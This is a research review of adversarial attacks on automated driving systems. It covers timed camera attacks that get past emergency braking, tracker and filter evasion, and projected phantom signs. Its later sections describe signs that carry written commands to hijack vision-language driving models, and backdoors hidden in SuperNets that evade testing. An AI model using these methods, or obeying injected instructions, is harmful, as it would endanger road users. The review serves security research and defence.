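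The first experiment measured the effect of timing with all safeguards switched off. Attacks that falsified the image at random times and for random durations succeeded in 3.5% of runs, while timed attacks using the same method succeeded in 100%. An engineer who tested the system only with randomly timed attacks would have seen about 35 collisions in 1,000 runs and might have judged it fairly robust.

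Good timing alone was not enough. When the researchers added random noise to the image at the critical moments, only 0.7% of attacks succeeded. With the same timing, an established method of computing perturbations succeeded 53.4% of the time.

The researchers then added a driver who reacts after 2.5 seconds, checks on the size of control commands, and emergency braking modelled on a UN regulation. Their best-known result under these conditions is that 82.6% of 1,000 simulated runs ended in a collision even though the driver and the command checks were active. In those runs, emergency braking was either switched off or relied on the same falsified camera images as the cruise control. The result is easy to misread because the paper describes it in two ways. The abstract calls it a "higher evasion rate than baselines", while the introduction calls it a success rate in the presence of a driver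 and safety features. Both descriptions give the same number because the other attack methods caused no collisions under these conditions.

When emergency braking had its own camera, which the attacker could not reach, the attack's success rate fell to 48.7%. The brakes came on in every run, but too late in nearly half of them. Zhou and colleagues attribute the delay to how gradually the car's state had changed.

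The same study also fills part of the gap left by the 2022 experiments, because the researchers repeated the earlier kind of attack, in which false commands go straight to the accelerator:

| Emergency braking | Collisions with false camera images | Collisions with false acceleration commands |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 82.6% | 81.9% |
| On, sharing the cruise control's camera | 82.6% | 20.3% |
| On, with a separate, unaffected camera | 48.7% | Not tested |

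The two attacks were about equally successful without emergency braking, but with it the false commands succeeded only a quarter as often, because the camera still showed the vehicle ahead at its true distance. The 2022 crash rate for acceleration attacks is therefore probably much too high for a car with working emergency braking. The rates for steering attacks may be more accurate, since emergency braking does not keep a car in its lane.

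In a further test, Zhou and colleagues recorded the control commands that the camera attack produced and replayed them directly, without altering the images. Only 34.5% of these attacks succeeded, compared with 82.6% of the camera attacks. Since the false commands were the same, most of the camera attack's advantage must have come from disabling emergency braking. Choosing the right moment puts the car in danger, but whether it then crashes depends heavily on how the attack affects emergency braking.

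The researchers did not test randomly timed attacks against these safeguards, so the study does not show how much timing matters when the safeguards are active. The 82.6% success rate also depends on the driver overlooking the altered image. When the simulated driver was sensitive enough to react to it in 79.6% of runs, the success rate fell to 20.4%, and at the most sensitive setting it fell to zero. Real people seem closer to the inattentive simulated driver. In a study with 30 participants in a parked car, nobody who watched videos with the two faintest versions of the perturbation said they would take over.

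The group also tried the attack on a real Lexus running OpenPilot. For safety, the vehicle ahead was a frame of plastic pipe with a picture of a car on the back, moved by remote-controlled robots. Without the attack, the Lexus followed the frame at a safe distance. Under attack, the Lexus hit the frame even though emergency braking had activated. The warning came 1.5 to 2.2 seconds before the impact, which would have been enough for the fastest of the drivers described earlier but not for one who needs 2.5 seconds. The Lexus was set to drive at 28 mph, so the test provides little evidence about motorway driving.

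### Learning the right moment from data

Jha, Cui and colleagues had earlier used machine learning to find the critical moments (*ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety*, 2020). In a simulator, they altered the camera image so that Apollo, Baidu's driving software, misjudged where a nearby vehicle or pedestrian was going. A small neural network, trained on simulated attacks, predicted how much safety margin the car would have left after an attack of a given length. The attack began only when the predicted margin was small enough.

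According to the paper's abstract, its attacks caused 33 times as much forced emergency braking as random attacks did. Timing explains only part of that difference. The target and type of deception were also random in the random attacks, which took place in a different scenario with mixed traffic and forced emergency braking in 3 of 131 runs.

Jha and colleagues also made a fairer comparison by removing only the network that chose the attack's start and duration. Over 851 runs with each version, the network raised the share of runs with emergency braking from 27.0% to 75.2%. In the 568 runs of each version where a collision was possible, it raised the share with a crash from 5.1% to 52.6%.

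Those crashes were not all collisions. The simulator stopped when objects came within four metres of each other, so the researchers counted an accident whenever the car's safety margin fell below four metres. This margin is the distance the car could travel without hitting anything, minus the distance it would need to stop with comfortable braking. Some of these cars might still have stopped in time by braking harder. But Apollo attempted emergency braking in every run counted as an accident, so it had recognised the danger, though late.

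The benefit of timing varied greatly with the attacker's aim. In one scenario, altered images made a pedestrian crossing the road seem to be moving out of the way. With timing, 84.1% of these attacks led to an accident, compared with 3.5% at random moments. When the aim was to make the car brake for a parked vehicle that appeared to pull out, timing raised the success rate from 50.0% to 94.6%. A car may brake for an imagined obstacle anywhere along a long stretch of road, but it hits a real obstacle only if it notices the obstacle in the last few metres, when it is too late to stop.

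Attacks that concealed a vehicle ahead were less successful, causing accidents in 17.3% to 31.7% of runs even when well timed. Jha and colleagues attribute this to the lidar, which detected vehicles from farther away than pedestrians. The system therefore relied on the camera alone for longer when approaching a pedestrian, so falsifying the camera's images had more effect.

Zhou and colleagues criticised this approach for needing large amounts of training data from random attacks. Their own rules came from an analysis of what the system does and needed no training. The learned method also depends on accurate predictions. Its estimate of the remaining margin was off by about 5 metres on average for vehicles and 1.5 metres for pedestrians, and attacks succeeded less often as the error grew. The two groups tested different software in different scenarios, so their success rates cannot be used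 to determine which approach is better.

### A few well-chosen steps

The idea of attacking only at selected moments comes from research on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) describes experiments with programs that had learned to play five Atari video games. Altering the game image only at selected moments reduced the programs' reward as much as altering it at every step, and took only a quarter as many alterations.

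Lost reward, such as a lost point in a video game, is a poor proxy for a crash, because an attack can also reduce a car's reward by making it drive slowly. In *Less is More*, Fan, Lei and colleagues (2024) therefore trained an attacking program by rewarding it only for collisions. It attacked four learned driving policies that had to turn left across traffic at a junction without signals. Each run lasted at most 30 steps, and the attacker could slightly alter what the policy observed about its own car and the six nearest vehicles.

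In medium traffic, the trained attacker altered an average of 2.0 to 3.4 steps per run, and the car crashed in 88% to 98% of runs. Attacking at every step, for an average of 17 to 23 steps per run, gave crash rates of 79% to 100%, so the additional alterations raised the crash rate little or not at all. Many of them probably came before the car had entered the junction, when there was nothing to hit.

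Fan and colleagues also tested an attack that pushed the policy towards random actions at nearly every step. It altered 22 to 26 steps per run and caused crashes in only 38% to 76% of runs. This shows that the number of alterations is a poor measure of an attack's danger, though the attacks being compared differ in their choice of action as well as their timing.

The trained attacker's success rate fell to between 64% and 84% when fewer vehicles were crossing, and returned to between 88% and 98% in heavy traffic. In lighter traffic there are fewer moments at which a wrong acceleration leads to a crash, and even a well-trained attacker cannot create more.

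These driving policies were much simpler than the software in a real car. They controlled only acceleration and had neither a camera nor a separate emergency brake. Some also drove poorly, and one crashed in 20% of runs even without an attack. The results support the idea that a few steps can decide the outcome, but they are weak evidence of how often such an attack would succeed on the road.

Finding those steps by trial and error is difficult for the attacker too. Fan, Lei and Chang (2025) report in *Sharpening the Spear* that a strict limit on the number of alterations makes training unstable, because the attacking program has fewer chances to explore and rarely succeeds. They therefore started training from examples of earlier successful attacks. A hazard analysis avoids this search, but it covers only the dangerous states that somebody has thought of, while a trained attacker may find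 others.

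## How long a false sensor input must last

In Fan and colleagues' experiments, altering the observations at two or three steps was enough to cause a crash, but those observations went straight to the program that chose the acceleration. In a car, a false detection usually goes through more stages before it can cause a crash. Tracking software combines it with earlier frames, the planner decides whether to respond, and the car takes time to change speed or direction. Each stage can absorb a brief error.

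### One bad frame and ten

Suppose a camera measures the gap to the vehicle ahead 20 times a second, and the software keeps a running estimate of it. A simple filter moves the estimate part of the way towards each new measurement:

new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (measurement − old estimate)

The number *k*, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the new measurement. With *k* = 0.2 and a constant true gap of 30 metres, an attacker who makes the camera measure 50 metres for *n* frames in a row makes the estimate wrong by 20 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ) metres.

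| Bad frames in a row | Duration | Estimated gap | Time to recover to within 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 s | 34.0 m | 0.35 s |
| 3 | 0.15 s | 39.8 m | 0.55 s |
| 5 | 0.25 s | 43.4 m | 0.60 s |
| 10 | 0.50 s | 47.9 m | 0.65 s |

One bad frame adds 4 metres to the estimate, which the car would hardly react to. Ten in a row add nearly 18 metres, and the estimate stays wrong for more than half a second after the camera is measuring correctly again.

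Errors from isolated bad frames barely accumulate. If one frame in eleven is bad, the error peaks at 4.4 metres and shrinks to about half a metre before the next bad frame. If one in four is bad, it peaks at 6.8 metres and never falls below 3.5.

A smaller *k* would further reduce the attack's effect, but it would also delay the response when the vehicle ahead really brakes. The filter can't distinguish the attack from real braking, so designers can't just increase the smoothing.

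Most driving software uses a more elaborate version, the Kalman filter. It predicts where an object should be in the next frame, compares the prediction with the measurement, and recalculates the weight at each step from the uncertainty of both. It also estimates the object's velocity, which makes it more sensitive to small errors. A vehicle that appears one metre further away than it did 0.05 seconds earlier seems to have gained 20 m/s. Even if only a tenth of that enters the filter's velocity estimate, the estimate is wrong by 2 m/s, and the predicted position keeps drifting after the images return to normal.

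Engineers often add a plausibility check that discards measurements too far from the tracker's prediction. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) tested such a check, set at a 99% statistical threshold, on a Kalman filter that tracked objects from camera and lidar data. The check still accepted sequences of false detections that moved consistently from one frame to the next. But because this tracker received detections five times a second, a sequence of five took about a second.

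### When a tracker adds or drops an object

A tracker starts to follow a new object only after the detector has found it in several frames in a row, and it keeps a lost object for a while in case the detector has merely missed it. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) gives the settings that earlier work recommended for a camera running at 30 frames a second. With these settings, the tracker starts to follow a new object after six frames in a row, or 0.2 seconds, and keeps a lost one for 60 frames, or two seconds.

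An attack that only hides a vehicle from the detector must therefore succeed for 60 frames in a row to erase it from such a tracker. Jia and colleagues conclude that the attack would have to fool the detector in more than 98% of frames, which no attack known at the time could do. Even at 98%, the chance of 60 successes in a row is only about 30% if each frame is independent.

Jia and colleagues found that shifting a vehicle's detected position worked better than hiding the vehicle. If the false detection is close enough to the real vehicle, the tracker matches it to the same object and gives that object a false velocity. The track then moves away on its own. When the true detections return, they no longer match it, so the tracker treats the real vehicle as a new object. The attack needed two or three consecutive frames on average. With three, it succeeded nearly every time, compared with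 at most 25% for attacks that only hid the vehicle.

The harm this would do depends on the direction of the error. If the track moves out of the car's path, the real vehicle is missing for the 0.2 seconds it takes to start tracking a new object. In the forward case from the earlier sections, the gap closes by only about 2 metres in that time. If the track of a parked vehicle moves into the car's path, the false obstacle can last two seconds, in which hard braking at 6 m/s² would slow the car by 43 km/h. Jia and colleagues suggest that both errors could cause crashes, but the false obstacle looks much more dangerous. They tested the attack on 20 recorded video clips, so no car responded to the errors.

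### From the tracker to the road

The planner may widen this difference. Because cruise control selects the speed profile with the lowest speed and risk, a false obstacle can slow the car as soon as it enters the calculation, while a false clear road has an effect only if nothing else requires the car to slow down. These designs protect people from missed obstacles but make false braking easier to cause.

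A car's inertia limits what a short error can do. Suppose a false input produces the strongest sideways acceleration allowed for driver assistance, 3 m/s², in a car with 0.9 metres to spare in its lane. After one frame of 0.05 seconds, the car has moved 4 millimetres and is drifting at 0.15 m/s, which lane centring can easily correct. After ten frames, it has moved 38 centimetres and is drifting at 1.5 m/s.

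Whether the car leaves the lane now depends on how quickly the software recovers. If the system immediately steers back just as hard, the car drifts another 38 centimetres and stops 15 centimetres short of the line. If a filter delays the correction by 0.2 seconds, the car drifts 30 centimetres more than that and crosses the line. These figures are rough, because the filter would also soften the start of the attack. Under these assumptions, half a second of false input is close to the minimum for a lane departure. Making a car hit the vehicle ahead usually takes longer. Zhou and colleagues found that false acceleration caused a hazard only if it lasted at least 1.5 seconds.

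Inertia offers less protection if the planner commits to a manoeuvre. A car that has started braking for a sign may keep braking after the sign disappears, so a brief input can have a long effect.

### Road signs shown for half a second

In *Phantom of the ADAS*, presented in 2020, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University tested a Tesla Model X and the Mobileye 630, a camera unit that warns the driver but does not control the car. They showed both systems images of objects that were not there, using a projector or a screen in or beside the road. The Tesla braked for a projected pedestrian and stopped for a stop sign hidden in an advertisement. The Mobileye unit displayed false notifications.

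The published durations for the Tesla differ. In *Demo* (2021), a short paper on the advertisement experiment, the stop sign appears in nine consecutive frames lasting 500 milliseconds. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021), summarising a *Wired* article, gives 0.42 seconds for the Tesla and 0.125 seconds for the Mobileye unit, and TechSpot's *Researchers show how hacked billboards could force Tesla's autopilot into a collision* gives the same figures. But the researchers' web page gives 125 milliseconds for the Tesla. This is probably the Mobileye figure misplaced, and about half a second is the safer value for the Tesla.

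An earlier experiment supports the shorter figure for Mobileye. In *MobilBye* (2019), the same group found that a Mobileye 630 PRO detected a projected speed limit sign shown for 100 milliseconds, but not one shown for less time. The researchers think the camera's frame rate set this minimum. If so, the unit did very little smoothing over time. In a road test, it displayed a limit of 90 km/h on a street where the limit was 30 km/h.

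The Tesla also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which could not have detected a solid object where the image was. Nassi and colleagues believe the car braked anyway because its makers would rather it stop for a false obstacle than hit a real one. This is a guess about the design, but it fits the asymmetry in the trackers.

These durations are for cars of 2020. Tesla has since moved to an end-to-end model, so the time a false input must last to affect its current software may be longer or shorter than half a second. A false sign could also have a longer effect in a system that stores the signs it detects, like those Wang studied.

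The necessary duration also depends on the target. A sign can trigger a decision by appearing once, whereas lane centring reads the lines continuously. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), the projector therefore kept false lane lines on the road throughout an eight-second attack window.

### A collision warning delayed by half a second

A short run of false measurements in a collision warning system can take away a driver's last chance to brake. *Sequential Attacks on Kalman Filter-based Forward Collision Warning Systems* (Ma, Sharp and colleagues, 2020) simulated a car travelling at 27 m/s behind a vehicle doing 17 m/s. A Kalman filter combined camera and radar measurements 20 times a second, and the warning turned red when the estimated gap became too short. The attacker knew how the filter worked and could alter only the camera measurements.

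Without an attack, the simulated driver began braking 1.2 seconds after the first red warning, with 14.6 metres left. Braking gently, at about 3.9 m/s², the driver needed 12.8 metres and avoided the collision. When the attacker suppressed the first ten red warnings, the driver began braking half a second later, with 9.6 metres left, and the cars collided.

The crash depends on the scenario's small safety margin. Without an attack, the driver stops with 1.8 metres to spare. Each missing warning takes away half a metre, so four suppressed warnings would have been enough to cause a collision. But a driver who braked at 5.2 m/s² could still have avoided it with all ten warnings suppressed, and most cars can brake much harder than that on a dry road. Even at the scenario's gentler braking rate, the car would have hit the other vehicle with a speed difference of only 5 m/s.

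Ma and colleagues also tested how much the attacker gained by starting early. When the attacker made smaller changes for 1.25 seconds before the first warning was due, the attack suppressed all ten warnings. These changes gradually moved the filter's estimate to a point where a further change would turn the warning off, without altering what the driver saw in the meantime. Without this preparation, one of the ten warnings got through. Ma and colleagues count this as a failed attack, but the warning lasted only a twentieth of a second and might not have helped, since their simulated driver responds only to warnings that persist.

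Preparation mattered more in the researchers' second scenario, where the attacker needed 40 false warnings in a row to make the driver brake in front of a following car. Without preparation, the first three warnings failed to appear, and the driver braked too briefly to cause a collision, even though the researchers assumed that the following driver was distracted. When the attacker prepared, only the first warning failed to appear, and the cars collided. The filter therefore resisted a sudden attack for one to three frames, or at most 0.15 seconds.

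That resistance was weak partly because the attacker could make large changes. The tightest limit the researchers set on the size of these changes prevented the attack from suppressing any warnings, but raising that limit by less than a third let it suppress all ten. The filter apparently limited only the range of distances and speeds and did not check for sudden jumps, so a check like the one described earlier might have rejected some of the false measurements. The radar's readings were correct throughout, but they did not prevent the attack because the filter averaged the two sensors' readings without checking why they disagreed.

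Emergency braking doesn't depend on the driver reacting, but later tests by Zhou and colleagues showed that it can also fail if it uses the same falsified data. End-to-end models have changed the problem more fundamentally, because they may have no separate filter that an attacker could study or a defender could rely on to limit the effect of a bad frame.

### One camera frame in eleven

In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) tested how two end-to-end models cope with intermittent bad frames. Transfuser combines camera and lidar data to predict the points the car should drive through. Interfuser does much the same, but also produces a readable map of the objects around the car and passes its plan through a safety controller. Both models drove a 1,130-metre route with dense traffic in the CARLA simulator, which updated 20 times a second and waited for the model's output at every step.

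The researchers disturbed only the camera images. They imitated three effects:

- Sound waves can disturb the motion sensors in a camera's image stabiliser, which then blurs the picture.
- Electromagnetic interference can corrupt the image on its way from the camera to the processor and leave coloured strips across it.
- A digital perturbation can add patterns that an object detector mistakes for objects.

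In all three cases, software altered the simulated images, and nobody directed sound or radio waves at a camera. The attacker could not examine or query the driving model.

The attack inserted a bad frame every 1, 4 or 11 steps (0.05, 0.2 or 0.55 seconds). The study scored each drive by the percentage of the route completed, reduced for every collision and traffic violation. A collision with another vehicle reduces the score by 40%. Without an attack, Transfuser scored 100 and Interfuser 74.

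| Disturbance | Transfuser: every frame | 1 in 4 | 1 in 11 | Interfuser: every frame | 1 in 4 | 1 in 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.13 | 18.0 | 36.0 | 1.5 | 26.1 | 70.0 |
| False objects, fainter | 23.4 | 1.1 | 60.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 42.0 |
| False objects, stronger | 5.4 | 21.6 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 35.0 | 42.0 |
| Coloured strips, low | 13.0 | 13.0 | 60.0 | 70.0 | 100 | 60.0 |
| Coloured strips, medium | 69.9 | 100 | 21.6 | 100 | 42.0 | 70.0 |
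| Coloured strips, high | 0.26 | 100 | 21.6 | 60.0 | 12.6 | 100 |

Both models drove very badly under continuous blur. Transfuser had 11 collisions, ran three red lights and got stuck after 65% of the route. Interfuser completed only 9% and spent nearly half of its driving outside its lane. Blurring fewer frames did less damage, as one would expect from the simple filter.

Sahu and colleagues go further and conclude that "intermittent perturbations are sufficient to induce catastrophic failures". The collision counts give this some support. When the attack disturbed one frame in eleven, Transfuser collided in all six runs and Interfuser in three of six. Neither model collided in its run without an attack.

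But the cars did not lose control in these runs. All 12 completed the route, and their average distance from the lane centre was between 0.09 and 0.22 metres, about the same as without an attack. Transfuser's score of 36 under occasional blur reflects two collisions, which are serious but a different kind of failure from leaving the lane and getting stuck.

The other results are hard to reconcile with a simple effect of frequency. In eight of the table's 12 combinations of model and disturbance, attacking more often did not consistently lower the score. With medium or high electromagnetic interference, Transfuser drove perfectly when one frame in four was bad but had three collisions when only one in eleven was. It had no collisions under continuous high interference, but it covered only 0.26% of the route.

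Sahu and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on whether the disturbance covers something important in the image at that moment. This is plausible, given how much timing mattered in the earlier experiments, but chance could also explain the effect. They acknowledge that the simulator has some randomness and that a small change in one command can alter the traffic for the rest of the drive. But they report only one result for each setting, with no repeated runs to show how much the score varies when the settings stay the same.

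Interfuser's baseline is especially weak. Without an attack, the car committed no violations, but it stopped unnecessarily so often that it ran out of time after 74% of the route. Three attacked runs scored 100 because the car finished in time and made no mistakes. In 12 of its 18 attacked runs, Interfuser ran one red light, but a single incomplete drive gives little idea of how often it would have done so without an attack.

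An intermittent attack can also last a long time. At an average speed of 30 km/h, the route would take 136 seconds, and an attack on one frame in eleven would disturb about 250 frames. The study doesn't show that a single bad frame or half-second burst can cause a crash, but it makes it likely that frequent blur can. Its results are good reason to retest sparse disturbances on many routes, with repeated runs. The study also proposes a detector for the three disturbances.

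### Perception errors are a poor guide to crashes

Closed-loop tests are slow and expensive, so researchers often apply a perturbation to recorded images and measure how wrong the model's output is. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) checked whether these measurements predict what happens on the road.

Researchers collected 72 kinds of camera and lidar perturbation, including noise, blur, fog and missing data, and first applied them to recordings. They then applied those that ran fast enough to the live sensor data of a Volkswagen Passat driving at 20 km/h on a public street with parked cars. They tested two driving systems, one that steered directly from camera images and a modular one that detected obstacles with lidar. The perturbations imitated faults and bad weather, and the researchers did not optimise them to deceive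 the software.

For the camera system, the average steering error on recordings had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the failure rate on the road. A value of 1 would mean that both measures ranked the perturbations in the same order, and 0 would mean that the rankings were unrelated. None of the five settings with the largest error was among the five with the highest failure rate. A filter that kept only fine detail caused very little error on recordings, but at its highest severity the car hit an obstacle near the end of the route. Simulated raindrops caused eight times as much error, but the car completed the route.

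Using the largest error instead of the average hardly improved the correlation, which was 0.55. Neither measure accounts for how long an error lasts or whether it occurs on a bend. A large steering error in a single frame may have no effect, while a smaller one that lasts through a turn can make the car hit the parked vehicles.

The predictions were worse for lidar. The failure rate had a correlation of 0.40 with the share of objects that the software failed to detect. Its correlation with the error in objects' positions was 0.19, too weak to distinguish from chance. One type of noise left about 96% of detections intact, but the car failed at all three severities. Randomly thinning out the lidar data left only 74% intact, yet the car completed the route even at the highest severity.

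Lambertenghi and colleagues saw parked vehicles briefly disappear and reappear during the drives, and they suggest that even a short gap can be enough for a collision. The lidar recordings contain five scans a second, so a vehicle missing from one scan is missing for 0.2 seconds. The automated car travels 1.1 metres in that time, which could matter when it is steering around a parked vehicle. However, the researchers did not measure how long the gaps lasted before each collision, and their detection rates for nearby vehicles cover only the drives that did not fail.

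Although the perturbation was present along the whole route, most lidar failures occurred at one point early on, and many camera failures occurred around the turn in the middle. The tests covered one car on one street at low speed, but they suggest that the duration of a false input has to be judged together with where it occurs.

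## Attacks prepared before the drive

A false road sign can deceive a car in half a second, but the attacker first has to find out which image works on which system. An attack described as fast may therefore have taken weeks to prepare. Execution time is the time the attacker then needs to compute the perturbation and show it to the car. Preparation time and execution time are both separate from the time-to-hazard.

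Slow preparation can shorten both the execution time and the time-to-hazard. If the attacker already has a working perturbation, execution only requires showing it or switching it on. The attacker can also choose one that causes a large error from the first frame, and wait until the car has little room. The car's inertia still sets a lower limit on the time-to-hazard.

Most of the papers that Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* report only an attack's effect on the victim, not how much effort went into it. They recommend reporting the one-time effort of developing an attack separately from the effort of each use, and counting failed attempts. They add that an attacker who wants to cause a crash may accept a great deal of effort to delay a single action by one vehicle, so the need for long preparation offers little protection by itself.

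### One step or ten

A white-box attacker can compute a perturbation most quickly by calculating once which changes increase the model's error, then altering all the input values accordingly. A more thorough method takes several smaller steps, recalculating after each one, and keeps the total change within the same limit.

*Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (Mohan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on an Audi Q8 test car at three junctions. The driving models received 97 numbers describing the car's motion, its position in the lane and up to ten nearby road users, and predicted the next 20 points of the car's path. The attack altered these numbers directly, so an attacker would first have to bypass or compromise perception.

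| Attack | Average error along the path | Error at the last point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05–0.07 m | 0.04–0.09 m |
| One step | 1.1–1.5 m | 1.9–3.0 m |
| Ten steps | 3.2–3.9 m | 5.3–8.0 m |

The ranges cover three models at each junction. Ten steps made the error at the last point 2.7 to 4.2 times as large as one step did, but one step may be enough to take a car out of its lane. If the points are a tenth of a second apart, as in the training recordings, the path covers two seconds. A sideways error of 1.9 metres in that time corresponds to an acceleration of about 1 m/s², at which a car leaves its lane in roughly 1.4 seconds. An error of 8 metres would need 4 m/s², more than driver assistance is allowed to use.

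The "real-time" in the title means that the models made their predictions live while the car was driving. Their output never reached the steering, so prediction errors could not affect what the car sensed next. Mohan and colleagues leave the time needed to compute the attack to future work, so the study is no evidence that an attacker could keep up with a moving car.

An attacker could probably run ten steps between two readings on models this small, the simplest of which has about 354,000 parameters. The vision-language-action model described at the start needed 89 to 169 milliseconds for a single run. Ten steps on that model would take at least 0.9 to 1.7 seconds on the same hardware, and by then the scene would have changed.

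The attack could change every number by up to 0.05, whatever its unit. That is five centimetres for a distance in metres, but if lane curvature is measured per metre, the same change turns a straight road into a bend with a radius of 20 metres. Some of the large errors may therefore come from large input changes that a plausibility check might have rejected.

### One perturbation for many images

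An attacker can avoid computing during the drive by finding a single perturbation that works on most images. For a model *f* that outputs a steering angle or speed, such a universal perturbation δ satisfies

|*f*(*x* + δ) − *f*(*x*)| > *e* for most images *x*

where *e* is the error the attacker wants and δ is bounded as before. The attacker looks for the δ that causes errors across a whole set of images instead of tailoring it to one. This takes longer to prepare, but the same pattern can then stay in place from frame to frame. It can therefore produce the unbroken run of false inputs that gets past a car's filters and trackers.

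In *UniAda*, Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026) computed such patterns for 14 videos of urban driving and three end-to-end models. Average steering errors for the three models were 29.2°, 25.6° and 3.5°, and average speed errors ranged from 11 to 22 km/h. A 3.5° error would be dangerous at speed if measured at the road wheels, but would hardly matter if measured at the steering wheel, which typically turns about 15 times as far.

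Zhang and colleagues had full access to the models and worked with recorded images, so a wrong steering angle never changed the next frame. They also designed each pattern for a particular driving video. A real attacker would need a pattern that still worked on a new drive, with different traffic and light, which may be difficult. Gu and colleagues describe an independent evaluation by Monteuuis and others of universal patterns meant to slow down object detectors. Those patterns stopped working on a different dataset, even when both datasets showed road traffic.

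### Signs that give orders

Vision-language models can read, so an attacker can give them written instructions. In *CHAI* (2025), Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues placed signs with short commands in view of such models. The attacker never touches the vehicle or its software, but must be able to query the same model beforehand and know the general instructions it runs on.

A sign with an obvious command often fails. In two of the paper's examples, the model stopped for pedestrians despite a sign telling it to drive on. The researchers therefore had a second language model propose phrases, tested them on a set of images, and then searched automatically for the most effective sign design. When the aim was to make the car proceed, well-chosen wording on a plain sign succeeded 66% of the time, and optimising the design as well raised this to 84%.

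The driving tests used DriveLM, a system that takes six camera images, asks a model a series of questions about them and chooses an action such as braking or turning left. With GPT-4o as the model, the attack succeeded on 81.8% of the images used to design the signs. It succeeded equally often on new images, so its success did not depend only on details of the first set.

| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
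|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM, new images | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Miniature car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Miniature car, sign beside the obstacle | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

The percentages are the share of cases in which the model named the action the attacker wanted. InternVL, a smaller open model, named that action for a third of the new DriveLM images even when they contained no sign, so the signs account for only 18 percentage points of its 51.3%.

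The DriveLM tests used only still images from a public dataset. For the miniature car, the researchers printed the signs and put another small robot in its way. They photographed the scene with the car's camera in different positions and lighting, and counted the model's answers. The 87.8% and 92.5% therefore measure how often the model's command was wrong, although the paper defines success as the car moving forward and colliding. One of GPT-4o's answers contained a warning that the vehicle could hit something, followed by a command to proceed because the sign suggested that this was safe.

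The paper includes a closed-loop test, but it used a drone in a simulator. A sign diverted the drone to an unsafe roof in 92% of runs.

These results come from systems very different from the cars now on the road. GPT-4o and InternVL are general-purpose models, and GPT-4o has long been superseded. Burbano and colleagues leave models trained specifically for driving to future work. A production car would probably also have emergency braking that works regardless of instructions on signs. Without it, a stationary car that followed the sign and accelerated at 2 m/s² would reach a pedestrian three metres ahead in 1.7 seconds, leaving little time to intervene.

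### Typing errors and a model that reasons

NVIDIA's Alpamayo driving models output a trajectory and a short explanation of the scene. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) tested whether errors in the models' text instructions would disturb either output. They changed capitalisation, scrambled words and altered individual characters, but left the camera images unchanged. An attacker would have to alter the text before it reached the model, perhaps through a voice interface.

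The abstract reports success rates of up to 89% and 72%, which come from very different tests. For the first, the researchers tried up to 100 corrupted versions of the text on each of 195 recorded scenes. In 89% of the scenes, at least one version changed how Alpamayo 1 described the relation between the car and an object. This rate measures what an attacker could find with time to prepare. The same search found versions that made the trajectory at least a metre worse in 34% of scenes with Alpamayo 1 and 12% with its successor, Alpamayo 1.5.

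For the 72%, Alpamayo 1 drove through 50 simulated clips while software corrupted the text at random at every step. Here there was no search, so the attack needed almost no preparation. It counted as successful if the car was on average at least half a metre further from the reference path than in the run without an attack, over several consecutive steps. The success rate depends heavily on that distance:

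| Extra deviation required | Alpamayo 1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 72% | 48% |
| 1 m | 58% | 34% |
| 2 m | 44% | 26% |
| 3 m | 32% | 20% |

Half a metre is less than the 0.9 metres that a car in the middle of its lane has to spare. Successful attacks on Alpamayo 1 added only about three or four collisions in the 50 clips. Some of the deviation may also be due to chance, since two runs without an attack can differ. Comparing such runs would show how often their differences pass the same threshold.

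In the recorded scenes, corrupted text sometimes lowered the share of Alpamayo 1's predicted paths that led to a collision. The share fell from 8.3% to 6.9% when the text changed the plan the model described, and from 9.1% to 6.7% when the text at least doubled the length of the model's explanation. But attacks that directly worsened the trajectory raised the collision rate, from 9.8% to 15.6% for Alpamayo 1 and from zero to 10.7% for Alpamayo 1.5.

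The likely reason is that the explanation has little control over the driving. Teymoorianfard and colleagues found only a weak correlation between changes in the two, so an attacker can corrupt what the model writes without making the car drive worse. (It is unclear how often this happened in the simulator. The paper's main text gives success rates of 48% to 62% for altering Alpamayo 1's reasoning, but an appendix gives 78% to 90% for what seems to be the same criterion.)

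Alpamayo 1.5 also left the road less often in some of the attacked simulator runs. Its rate of leaving the road was high even without an attack, and an attack on a car that is already failing can replace one failure with another. The researchers warn against reading the change as a gain in safety.

Malicious instructions had little effect on the model when they were spelled correctly, and its average trajectory error fell slightly. This gives some reason to think that a model trained for driving would be less affected by CHAI's signs than GPT-4o was, but it doesn't settle the question, because the instructions were given as text and not as part of the scene.

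### Backdoors

Backdoor attacks take the longest to prepare, starting before the car has its software. A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and that stays dormant until a trigger appears, such as a particular mark on a road sign. The attacker plants training examples that pair the trigger with a wrong answer. The model learns this pairing but still reads ordinary signs correctly, so it passes the usual tests. On the road, the attacker only has to put the trigger in the car's view.

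In *VillainNet*, Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues (2025) hid backdoors in SuperNets, networks that each contain up to 10¹⁹ smaller networks with shared parameters. A device can switch between these subnetworks as conditions change. In the paper's example, a car uses an accurate but slow subnetwork when driving slowly through a storm and a faster one in sunshine.

Shared parameters make it hard to keep a backdoor hidden. When the researchers trained the whole SuperNet on poisoned data, nearly every subnetwork responded to the trigger, so a defender could have found the backdoor by testing almost any of them. Even when they trained only one subnetwork, the behaviour spread to many others. VillainNet penalises this spread during training. The attack then succeeded about 99% of the time in the chosen subnetwork, while most others behaved normally. An attacker could use this to tie the backdoor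 to a speed or type of weather, and so choose months in advance when the danger would arise.

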